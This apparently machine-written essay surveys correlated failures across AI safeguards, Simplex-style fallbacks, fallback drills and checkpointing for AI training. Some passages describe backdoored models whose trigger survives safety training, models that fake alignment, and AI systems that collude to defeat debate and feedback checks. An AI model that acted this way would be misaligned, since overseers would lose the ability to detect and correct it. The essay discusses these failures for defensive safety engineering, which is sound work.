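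Beaumaster and Schrater measured this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. In their version, each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Models read records of the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which convention each player was using. The same model answered separately for each of three observers of a player, and the team was at risk if all three answers were wrong.

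| Judging players who had received a hint | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three copies wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three copies wrong, as measured | 16% | 9% |
| Independent observers that three copies are worth | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row comes from Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, with repeated answers from one model in place of programmers. If p is the chance that a single copy misjudges a given player, then all n copies fail together with probability E[pⁿ], and the equivalent number of independent observers is

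n_eff = ln P(all n wrong) / ln E[p].

This equals n if p is the same for every player, and falls to 1 if each player is either always or never misjudged. Opus 5.5, the better model, was closer to the second case. When one copy of it misread a player, the other three copies in the sample also did so 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the errors that Opus 5.5 eliminated were ones that a second opinion would have caught anyway. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer made no difference, although it used thirteen times as much text. Different Claude models watching the same player were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for copies of Opus 5.5, even though they were individually less accurate.

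The same reasoning limits what Christiano's committees can achieve. When a question has only two possible answers, as in the Hanabi test, adding members makes the committee more likely to give whichever answer a single copy usually gives. As the committee grows, its error rate therefore approaches the share of questions that a single copy gets wrong more than half the time. Committees can be very effective against occasional slips, but they don't correct a model's settled misconceptions, which, judging by the Hanabi test, cause most of a strong model's errors.

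### From models to safeguards

A developer may instead combine different safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and also filtering its output. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates its appeal with ten layers that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent and 0.1 if they coincide completely. Real layers will lie somewhere in between. Under the beta-factor model, if just 1% of each layer's failures affect all ten at once, the probability of total failure is about 0.001, ten million times higher than if the failures were independent.

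Some safeguards already overlap more than their designers intended. Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, a trigger phrase that sets off bad behaviour. Human feedback, fine-tuning on harmless examples and adversarial training together failed to remove it. The developers of unlearning proposed it as a complement to refusal training because it should delete dangerous knowledge, but Goel and colleagues mention that it turned out to work in much the same way.

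Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for aligning an AI (getting it to do what people intend) against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on judgements of its output. The judgements come from people in human feedback, another model in AI feedback, and a weaker supervisor in weak-to-strong training. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.

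| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model pretends to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
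| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes the model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

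The three kinds of feedback fail under nearly all the same conditions, which is unfortunate because they are also the cheapest safeguards and fit best with how companies train models now. Adding AI feedback to human feedback doesn't protect against any of the conditions under which human feedback fails. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since only the last condition in the table makes both fail. They would also prioritize research on a safeguard with unusual failure conditions over research on a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

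Dung and Mai describe their theoretical analysis as exploratory. Nobody ran the seven techniques on a common set of failures, and some do not yet exist in a usable form. The entries in their grid are also debatable. The grid lists iterated amplification as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but Dung and Mai say in their discussion that it may be vulnerable to both. Two layers that share no failure condition can still fail together if their conditions tend to occur together. For example, a model that pretends to be aligned, which defeats representation engineering, may well also collude with its opponent in a debate.

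The four-step test can be applied to safeguards that do exist. For a model that writes code and a checker that reviews it, the ratio Ghanem uses reduces to the checker's miss rate on the writer's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws that testers planted independently. If the checker misses 30% of the first and 10% of the second, the pair lets through three times as many flaws as it would if their failures were independent. Ghanem also lists things the two might share, including training data, a common ancestor model, the vendor's training procedure, and tools and prompts. Choosing another vendor mainly changes the training procedure, since most vendors use the same public text and code. A program that checks code against fixed rules differs more from the writer because it wasn't trained on that data, but it finds only the kinds of flaws its rules describe. Neither kind of checker will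 detect an error in the specification itself. Nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and attack software all fail together, as Ghanem more broadly claims.

### The comparison with nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have the most developed rules for layering safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) takes three principles from nuclear engineering: independence between layers, diversity of design, and backups. The layers also correspond to successive stages of an accident. In one international scheme, the first of five levels prevents deviations from normal operation, and the last limits the harm after a release of radioactive material.

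Ee and colleagues illustrate the need to check whether safeguards fail together with a near-accident in January 1961, when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, leaving only a low-voltage switch. Although the four mechanisms were different, the same crash caused three of them to fail.

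They then explain why AI developers should not copy the nuclear rules directly. Operators can shut a reactor down, and much of nuclear defence in depth depends on being able to return to that safe state. Engineers can also estimate failure rates more easily for reactor hardware than for software. Most plants follow one of a few well-understood designs, and serious accidents tend to unfold in a similar order. AI systems vary far more and change within months.

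The last difference is that people deliberately look for weak points in AI systems. This is the biggest problem for calculations of joint failure rates, because the formulas average over inputs from ordinary use, while an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that gets past every layer. Even if two filters never fail together in a million ordinary requests, there may still be an input that gets past both. A low joint failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers, and tests should include people who search for shared failures. Ee and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a better model, since its practitioners have long dealt with determined opponents and rapid change.

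### An imperfect AI as a second check on people

If AI models resemble each other too much to check one another well, they might still check people. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this case in answer to a study that judged current models unsafe for scientific laboratories because they could not identify more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that the models would not be working alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, both miss

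0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,

so 6% of hazards get through instead of 20%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who notices half, the AI would reduce the missed share from 50% to 15%.

The multiplication assumes that the errors are independent. With the same two accuracies, the share of hazards that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 20%, and at the upper end the AI adds nothing. Radpour expects a low figure because people and machines err from different causes. People get tired, concentrate on one task and miss what is beside it, or grow used to a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and a language model does none of these. This is plausible, but Radpour offers no experiment on hazards to support it. There is also some evidence against it. In earlier image-recognition work cited by Goel and colleagues, models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. The model also learned about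 laboratory safety from what people wrote, so both may miss a hazard that isn't in the textbooks.

Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is better evidence that the arrangement can work, though it does not show how independent the doctors' errors were from the AI's.

A researcher with an AI assistant may also look less carefully, as Sagan's guards did when they counted on each other. If the researcher's and the AI's errors stay independent, the researcher's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to about 33% before the pair did worse than the researcher had done alone. But if the researcher starts to accept whatever the AI concludes, the pair misses everything the AI misses, which is 30% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. Radpour regards this uncritical deference as the most dangerous case.

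The order in which the researcher and the AI list hazards probably matters a good deal. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's answer first no longer judges independently of it. Beaumaster and Schrater found something similar among human forecasters. Teammates who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together about 15% more often than forecasters on different teams, while forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. The teams may have differed in other ways, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have been the cause. Still, having the researcher write down the hazards before seeing the AI's list takes little effort. The two lists also provide the records for the test, provided that someone has planted a few hazards that both should find.

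## Keeping a simpler system ready to take over

Voting needs several components that are all good at the same job, but a fallback can be much worse at the job than the main system, because it only has to prevent harm when the main system goes wrong. Engineers can therefore make it simple enough to check thoroughly. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known way of doing this, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the simpler one and gains the features of the more complex one.

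*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Bubble Sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. A faster program may be too complicated to prove correct, but an engineer can still use it by setting a timer, allowing it only to rearrange the items, and then checking in a single pass that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correct list even when the fast program fails.

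Foo's slides on Sha's original paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, contrast its approach with N-version programming. Splitting a budget between diverse versions may raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. It matters more to have a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions by itself.

### What the switch does

Commands to a moving machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command has taken effect. The system repeats four steps, usually many times a second:

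1. The capable controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. The switch predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple, verified controller could keep the machine safe from that state, the switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the switch discards the command and gives control to the simple controller. Some designs hand control back once the machine has recovered.

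*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The switch therefore has to hand over control while the state is still recoverable, before any limit is broken.

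Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary software uses control laws that had been in service on the Boeing 747 for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions in which the older laws could fly it stably.

### Stopping a car in time

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the braking rate, the distance it needs is

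d = vt + v²/2a = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

The switch has to act before the gap is that small, because the car keeps moving until the next check. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² in the meantime, the car could cover another 2 m and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 44.5 m to stop, so the switch must act once the gap is down to 46.5 m.

This figure depends on the assumption about the brakes. On a wet road where they slow the car at 3 m/s², the car needs 77 m to stop, and a switch that waited until the obstacle was 46.5 m away would let the car hit it at more than 13 m/s. Assuming a wet road at all times would prevent this, but then the car would brake in dry weather for obstacles that the learned controller had plenty of time to steer around. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*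 (2026) also concludes, more generally, that a switching rule is limited by how well its designers can describe the states from which the fallback can recover.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has been in service on American F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may faint in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. The system intervenes late by design because the US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when a collision would otherwise happen. Before it entered service, a test team flew 141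 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) earlier counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots up to July 2020, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 and 12. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, so it has already saved more people than expected. The counts of saves come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. But the individual saves are fairly convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has few other ways to survive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy is about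 to adopt the system too, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel plans to fit it to its own F-16s.

Avoiding the ground is unusually well suited to a fallback because the ground doesn't move, engineers know exactly how an F-16 climbs, and one manoeuvre prevents nearly every collision of this type. The system doesn't prevent mid-air collisions, to which AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses.

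The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system shares parts with the aircraft it protects. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it depends on that computer's data. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) finds the same weakness in Simplex designs generally: safety is guaranteed only if the switch and the simple controller run in every cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the guarantee. Sha suggests putting the simple controller on a separate chip that does not need the operating system.

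### Guards for learned controllers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the general case for simple guards around AI. If engineers have tested a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about even. For aircraft, engineers supplement this limited evidence by understanding the design in detail, which nobody can yet do for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the network as little as possible and guard it with components that engineers can verify. An unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is an easy case, because ordinary navigation software can determine the aircraft's position and turn it back.

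A car is harder to guard because the guard needs to measure the distance to obstacles, and most software that recognises obstacles is a neural network. A guard that relies on the main system's obstacle detection will miss any pedestrian the main system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard with its own simple radar would avoid this dependence, but it might also brake hard for a cardboard box.

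Bloomfield and Rushby take their compromise from nuclear plants, which have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that steps in to keep the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. In a car, a second AI system could treat everything on the road as an object to avoid, with a conventional emergency brake behind it. They accept that nobody can show that the two AI systems fail independently. They need the second one only to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate, and the safety claim depends on the brake. This seems a sensible way to use components whose failures are correlated.

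Guards can be faulty too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested a self-driving golf cart that sometimes misclassified an object at a safe distance as too close, and a single such error made it stop completely. On other occasions its safety monitor braked much later than it should have. One proposed remedy for the false alarms was to wait for several brake signals in a row, but at 20 m/s, waiting for two more signals 0.1 seconds apart adds 4 m to the stopping distance. Several of the faults, including the forced stops, appeared on the physical cart but not in a fully virtual simulation, so simulation alone is a poor test of a fallback.

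Newer designs do not need a fallback verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this alternative alongside the older approach. For each command, the switch in the car would work out the whole braking manoeuvre that could follow and check that it ended short of the obstacle. If the check failed, the car would carry out the last manoeuvre that had passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that such a design is safe and used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex arrangement for machines controlled with the help of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. All these designs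 still need a correct prediction of how the machine will move.

### What could take over from a general-purpose AI

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to read incoming test results and put the urgent ones first. It has four possible fallbacks.

| Fallback | What it would do | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An older model | The same job, somewhat less well | A flaw that both models share |
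| Conventional software | Flag every figure outside a fixed range | Results written as free text |
| Human staff | Read everything | Too few people, or people out of practice |
| A stop | Nothing | Urgent results that wait unread |

The older model is the most convenient fallback because the provider can redirect requests to it. Some self-improving agents similarly return to an earlier program. But the older model probably shares much of its training data with the new one, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) may work on both. Conventional software is closest to Sha's simple controller. The hospital would probably do best to combine this software with staff, so that fixed rules flag the most alarming figures immediately while people work through the rest.

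Designing the switch is much harder. For the car, speed, gap and braking rate determine which states are recoverable. Nobody has a comparable formula for a model that gives medical advice, writes code and sends emails. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can predict the hazards of a single-function system from its function and surroundings, but for a general-purpose model they would have to consider every possible use.

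Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim to fill this gap. They would combine a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification. Because the world model may be wrong, a monitor would compare its predictions with events and hand control to a fallback if they diverged. This is essentially Simplex with a far larger model in the switch. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals speculative. The handover would also happen just when the world model had turned out to be wrong, so if the proof that the fallback is safe relied on the same model, it would no longer hold.

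For a narrow job, a company can instead arrange the work so that it knows what is recoverable. Suppose an agent places orders that suppliers will cancel for free within 24 hours. Someone inspects the orders every eight hours, and the staff, working in shifts, can cancel 50 an hour. A bad order is at most eight hours old when an inspector finds it, which leaves 16 hours, enough to cancel 800 orders. The switch can be a counter that stops the agent at 800 orders between inspections. The counter protects only against bad orders, though. Nobody can take back an emailed password, so the company also has to deny the agent access to passwords.

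### How a fallback decays

If the company halves its review team, the safe limit falls to 400 orders, but the counter will keep allowing 800 until someone changes it. Such cuts are tempting because a team that rarely has anything to cancel looks wasteful.

People also lose skills they don't use. An American safety committee for private and other non-airline flying warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). And a human fallback often has to take over at a bad moment. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly.

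Meanwhile, other people and systems come to depend on the AI. Because the hospital's model reads results quickly, doctors may order more tests. The hospital may plan its staffing around the model's urgency scores and hire nurses who have never sorted results themselves. After a few years, switching the model off could endanger patients, though it would have been harmless in the first month. Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher with a background in ecology, argues in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* that this dependence makes the economic cost of shutting down so high that people probably won't do it unless they have a working backup. Maharaj recommends always keeping a human backup.

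### Proposals to require fallbacks

Some AI safety writers want regulators to require tested fallbacks for widely used AI, much as hospitals have to keep backup power. For example, a provider that learns its cyber-defence model may be helping attackers would notify customers, send their requests to an older model with adjusted prompts, and keep security staff on call until it had fixed the problem. A similar proposal for chemical plants would require each plant to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI, list the conditions for switching the AI off, and give its control-room operators the authority to do so without waiting for a distant AI team.

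The main argument for requiring companies to maintain fallbacks is that a company keeps the profits from leaving a dangerous system on, while other people bear much of the harm. Without a requirement, companies will therefore invest too little in fallbacks. Some laws already require backup plans. Fallbacks have considerable costs. If a service cannot be down for more than a few seconds, its fallback has to be loaded on computers that are otherwise idle, and staff have to spend working hours practising a job that the AI normally does. It would make sense to exempt services that can stop without hurting anyone, such as a chatbot that helps with homework.

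One objection is that if the last model everyone trusts is five years old, returning to it could mean giving up most of what the service now does. The rule would also do little about AI running on computers that no provider controls, and its costs would fall mainly on companies that obey the law. Sagan's worry about guards applies here too, since customers might give an AI riskier work because they have a fallback. These objections limit what a requirement could achieve, but they don't seem strong enough to rule it out for hospitals and power grids, where the alternative is an AI that nobody dares to switch off. A more practical danger is that companies would write fallback plans and never test them.

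### How a drill shows that a fallback works

In a drill, the hospital would hide the model's output from the staff on duty and have them sort the results without it. The model would keep running so that a supervisor could see its output and step in if the staff missed something urgent. Before the drill, the hospital would set limits on how long the staff may take to get the work under control, how long an urgent result may wait, and how many urgent results they may miss.

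A drill has to last long enough to show whether a backlog is building up. Suppose 300 results arrive each hour and the staff can read 250. After an hour they are 50 results behind, which is 12 minutes' work, and the fallback appears adequate. After 72 hours they are 3,600 behind, and a new result waits more than 14 hours if they read in order of arrival. Drills should also include night shifts and the newest staff. A provider should sometimes withdraw a model from many customers at once in a drill, because hospitals that could each manage alone may all need the same temporary staff or the same servers for the older model.

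The switch needs its own tests. Testers can feed it false readings to see whether it activates when it should and only then, and the person with authority to turn the AI off should actually do so during the drill. Afterward, the AI can return at first as an adviser while staff keep making the decisions. This gives staff more practice and shows whether they can still tell when the AI is wrong.

Passing one drill is modest evidence. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, 72 hours without a failure give only about even odds that the next 72 will also be free of failures, unless there are other reasons for confidence. Drills are much better at exposing large problems, such as a shortage of staff or a forgotten password, than at estimating the rate of rare errors. They also update the figures used for the switch. If the purchasing company's staff cancel only 30 orders an hour in a drill, the agent's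 limit should come down from 800 to 480.

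## Saving states, and how often to save them

A fallback keeps the work going while the main system is down, but operators still have to get the main system running again. Unless they are willing to start from scratch, they need a saved state to return it to.

### Copying everything

The simplest checkpoint is a full copy. The program pauses, copies its memory to storage that will survive a crash, marks the copy as complete and resumes. After a crash, it loads the last complete copy and repeats whatever it had done since. It should keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, because a crash while saving could otherwise leave it with neither.

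The copy has to include everything that affects what the program does next. For an AI model in training, the weights are only part of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the running averages kept by the optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights), the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators, the step count and the current position in the training data. A model restored from its weights alone would still answer questions, but its training would resume with steps of the wrong size, and perhaps on examples it had already seen.

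### Logging each change before making it

Full copies suit the shop's ledger badly, because restoring one loses every sale since the last save. Databases therefore use write-ahead logging, in which the program records each change in a log before it changes the data on disk. The best-known version comes from Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, in *ARIES*, a 1992 paper from IBM. Each log entry has a serial number and enough information to repeat the change or reverse it. ARIES relies on two rules:

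- A log entry must be in safe storage before the changed data overwrite the old data on disk. The database can then always reverse the change.
- A transaction, which is a group of changes that must happen together or not at all, counts as complete only when all its log entries are in safe storage. The database can then always repeat it.

Suppose Anna moves £50 from her gift card to her daughter's while Ben is buying a lamp with his own card. The power fails before Ben's order is complete. The log survives, but most of the changes have not reached the database's disk.

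| Log entry | Change | Already on disk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna's card: £80 to £30 | No |
| 2 | Lamps in stock: 12 to 11 (Ben's order) | Yes |
| 3 | Daughter's card: £10 to £60 | No |
| 4 | Anna's transfer complete | |
| 5 | Ben's card: £40 to £15 | No |

When the power returns, the database goes through the log three times:

1. *Analysis.* It reads forward from the last checkpoint and finds that Ben's order is unfinished. An ARIES checkpoint is only a short list of open transactions and unsaved data, so taking one hardly interrupts normal work.
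2. *Redo.* It repeats every change that is missing from the disk, including Ben's payment. Each page of data carries the number of the last change made to it, so the database can tell that the stock figure already includes entry 2 and skips it. The data are now exactly as they were when the power failed.
3. *Undo.* It reverses the unfinished order, latest change first. Ben's card goes back to £40 and the stock to 12.

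The power may fail again during the repair, so ARIES logs each reversal, together with a pointer to the next change to reverse. If the second failure comes just after Ben gets his £25 back, the next recovery moves on to the lamp. Some earlier systems could reverse the same change several times, or reverse their own reversals, and Mohan and colleagues report that this caused severe problems for customers.

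A log also lets the shop cancel one order without disturbing the others, which restoring a full copy cannot do. Logging would suit an AI agent's files and notes for the same reason. It is impractical for the weights of a model in training, because each step changes nearly all of them, so a log of old and new values would grow by about twice the model's size at every step.

### Recovery blocks

Reloading a saved state does not cure a solid fault in the program, so in the 1970s Brian Randell devised recovery blocks, which also switch to a different routine. As Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, puts it, the aim is to cope with design faults left in the software as well as with hardware that occasionally malfunctions. A recovery block works as follows:

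1. Save the state.
2. Run the preferred routine.
3. Test the result, and carry on if it passes.
4. If it fails, restore the saved state, run a different routine and test again.
5. If no routine passes, report the failure to the larger program, which may have a recovery block of its own.

For example, the shop might plan its delivery vans' routes with a new program and keep last year's program as the alternative. The test could check that every parcel is in exactly one van and that no van is overloaded. Only one program normally runs, so this approach takes less computing than N-version programming, but it depends heavily on the test. This test is incomplete, unlike the check Sha could use for a sorted list, because a delivery plan can pass it and still send a van across the city twice.

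Suppose the new program is wrong 1% of the time and the test catches 90% of wrong plans. Then 0.1% of plans are wrong and still go out, however good the alternative is. If the old program also fails in half of the cases where the test has caught the new one, the test catches most of those failures too, so the shop gets no plan about 0.4% of the time and only another 0.05% of plans go out wrong. Weaknesses that the two programs share therefore mostly leave the shop without a plan, whereas vans go to the wrong place because the test misses errors.

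### Programs that send each other messages

Saving is harder when several programs depend on each other. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) defines a set of saved states as consistent if every message that one program has received also appears as sent in the sender's saved state, since a correct run could not include a message that was received but never sent. A message that was sent but not yet received does no harm, provided that something delivers it after the restart.

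Suppose the shop's order program and stock program save their states without consulting each other.

| Time | Order program | Stock program |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Saves | Saves |
| 9:05 | Receives message 1 | Sends message 1 |
| 9:10 | Saves | |
| 9:15 | Sends message 2 | Receives message 2 |
| 9:20 | | Saves |
| 9:25 | Receives message 3 | Sends message 3 |
| 9:30 | Saves | |
| 9:35 | Sends message 4 | Receives message 4 |
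| 9:40 | Crashes | |

The order program returns to its 9:30 state, in which it has not sent message 4. But the stock program has already received that message, so it has to go back to 9:20. This cancels message 3, which the order program had received by 9:30, so the order program goes back to 9:10. That cancels message 2 and sends the stock program back to 9:00, which cancels message 1 and sends the order program back to 9:00 too. Engineers call this chain of rollbacks the domino effect. Both programs lose 40 minutes of work, although the order program had saved its state ten minutes before the crash.

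Coordinated checkpoints prevent it. In a simple version, a coordinator tells both programs to stop sending, waits for messages already sent to arrive, has both save, and lets them continue once both have confirmed. If they had done this at 9:30, each would have lost ten minutes. But every program has to wait for the slowest one, and programs that did not fail have to roll back too.

Programs can also log their messages and replay them after a crash, which avoids the domino effect without coordination. Replay works only if a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order always does the same thing, so anything that could turn out differently has to go in the log. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a group of AI agents would have to log the models' replies as well as their prompts.

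These methods also assume that a program stops when it fails. Elnozahy and colleagues exclude programs that keep running and send wrong messages. They treat output to the outside world separately, since rolling back a cash machine's software does not return the money it has dispensed.

Large AI training runs fit these assumptions quite well. Thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the calculations, work through each training step together, so they can all save at the same step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when all the GPUs pause together, for instance to finish a checkpoint, the data centre's power use can suddenly change by tens of megawatts.

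### Young's interval

A program that saves too often spends its time saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. Let C be the time that a save takes, M the mean time between failures, and T the working time between saves. Saving takes up a share of about C/T. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and wastes T/2, and there is one failure in every M, so repeated work takes up a share of about T/(2M). The total share lost is

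L = C/T + T/(2M).

L is smallest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM).

At this interval the program loses as much time to saving as to repeated work, and L = √(2C/M).

In 1974, when computer centres mostly relied on rules of thumb, Young published the formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. On an IBM machine he knew, a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, so the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes and a loss of about 2.4%.

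If the estimate of M is wrong by a factor of four, the program saves half or twice as often as it should, which raises the lost time only 25% above the minimum. Restarting also adds to the lost time, but Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, found that it does not change the best interval once the calculation allows for failures during the restart. In Daly's simulations, the simple approximation worked well when saves took five minutes and failures were a day apart, but it did not work at all when failures were fifteen minutes apart.

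Two of Young's assumptions matter more than his mathematics. He treated failures as random, while admitting that they tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. He also assumed that failures are detected immediately. His formula therefore gives the interval between saves but not the number of old saves to keep, which depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed.

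### Interruptions in AI training

During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs in 2024, Meta counted 466 interruptions. Forty-seven were planned and 419 were not, so an unexpected one came about every 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. Meta attributed about 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automated recovery handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to step in significantly only three times. If each save had stopped training for one minute, Young's formula would give

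T = √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes, and L = √(2/186) ≈ 10%.

Meta reported that more than 90% of the time was spent on useful training. The rest also had to cover restarts, so each save probably paused training for less than a minute. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that large systems run most of the save in the background over several minutes and typically stop training only for seconds. With a five-second stop, the best interval for Llama 3 would have been under six minutes, and about 3% of the time would have been lost.

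A developer can also save to two places. A copy on a machine's own disk is quick to make but may be lost if the machine fails, while a copy on shared storage takes longer but survives. *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) shows that the minimum loss with both is roughly the sum of one Young-type term for each kind of save. Suppose local copies take six seconds and are enough to recover from nine failures in ten, while shared copies take a minute. At Llama 3's failure rate, the loss is about 3.1% for local copies plus 3.3% for shared copies, or 6.4% in total, compared with 10% for shared copies alone.

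Some failures are not noticed at once, although Young assumed that all are. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error. By the time anyone finds such a fault, the program may have saved the wrong results as part of its state.

Training clusters have grown since 2024. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the chance that GPU failures alone will cause a breakdown within three hours at 91% for a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs. Llama 3's training was interrupted about every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job with 100,000 of them would stop about every half hour. This estimate is rough, because the same rule fits poorly when applied to smaller jobs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs, and scaling up from that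 figure would predict an interruption every half hour for Llama 3.

At this scale, restarting matters as much as saving. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), researchers from Meta and elsewhere report that when every GPU had to stop for each failure, training stalled for ten minutes each time and only 44% of the time was spent on useful training. They divided the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and catches up, while the others continue without rolling back. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%, without noticeably harming the finished model. The gain is large, though the figures come from the method's developers. Identical copies are enough here because hardware mostly fails one machine at a time.

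### Going back after a jump in the loss

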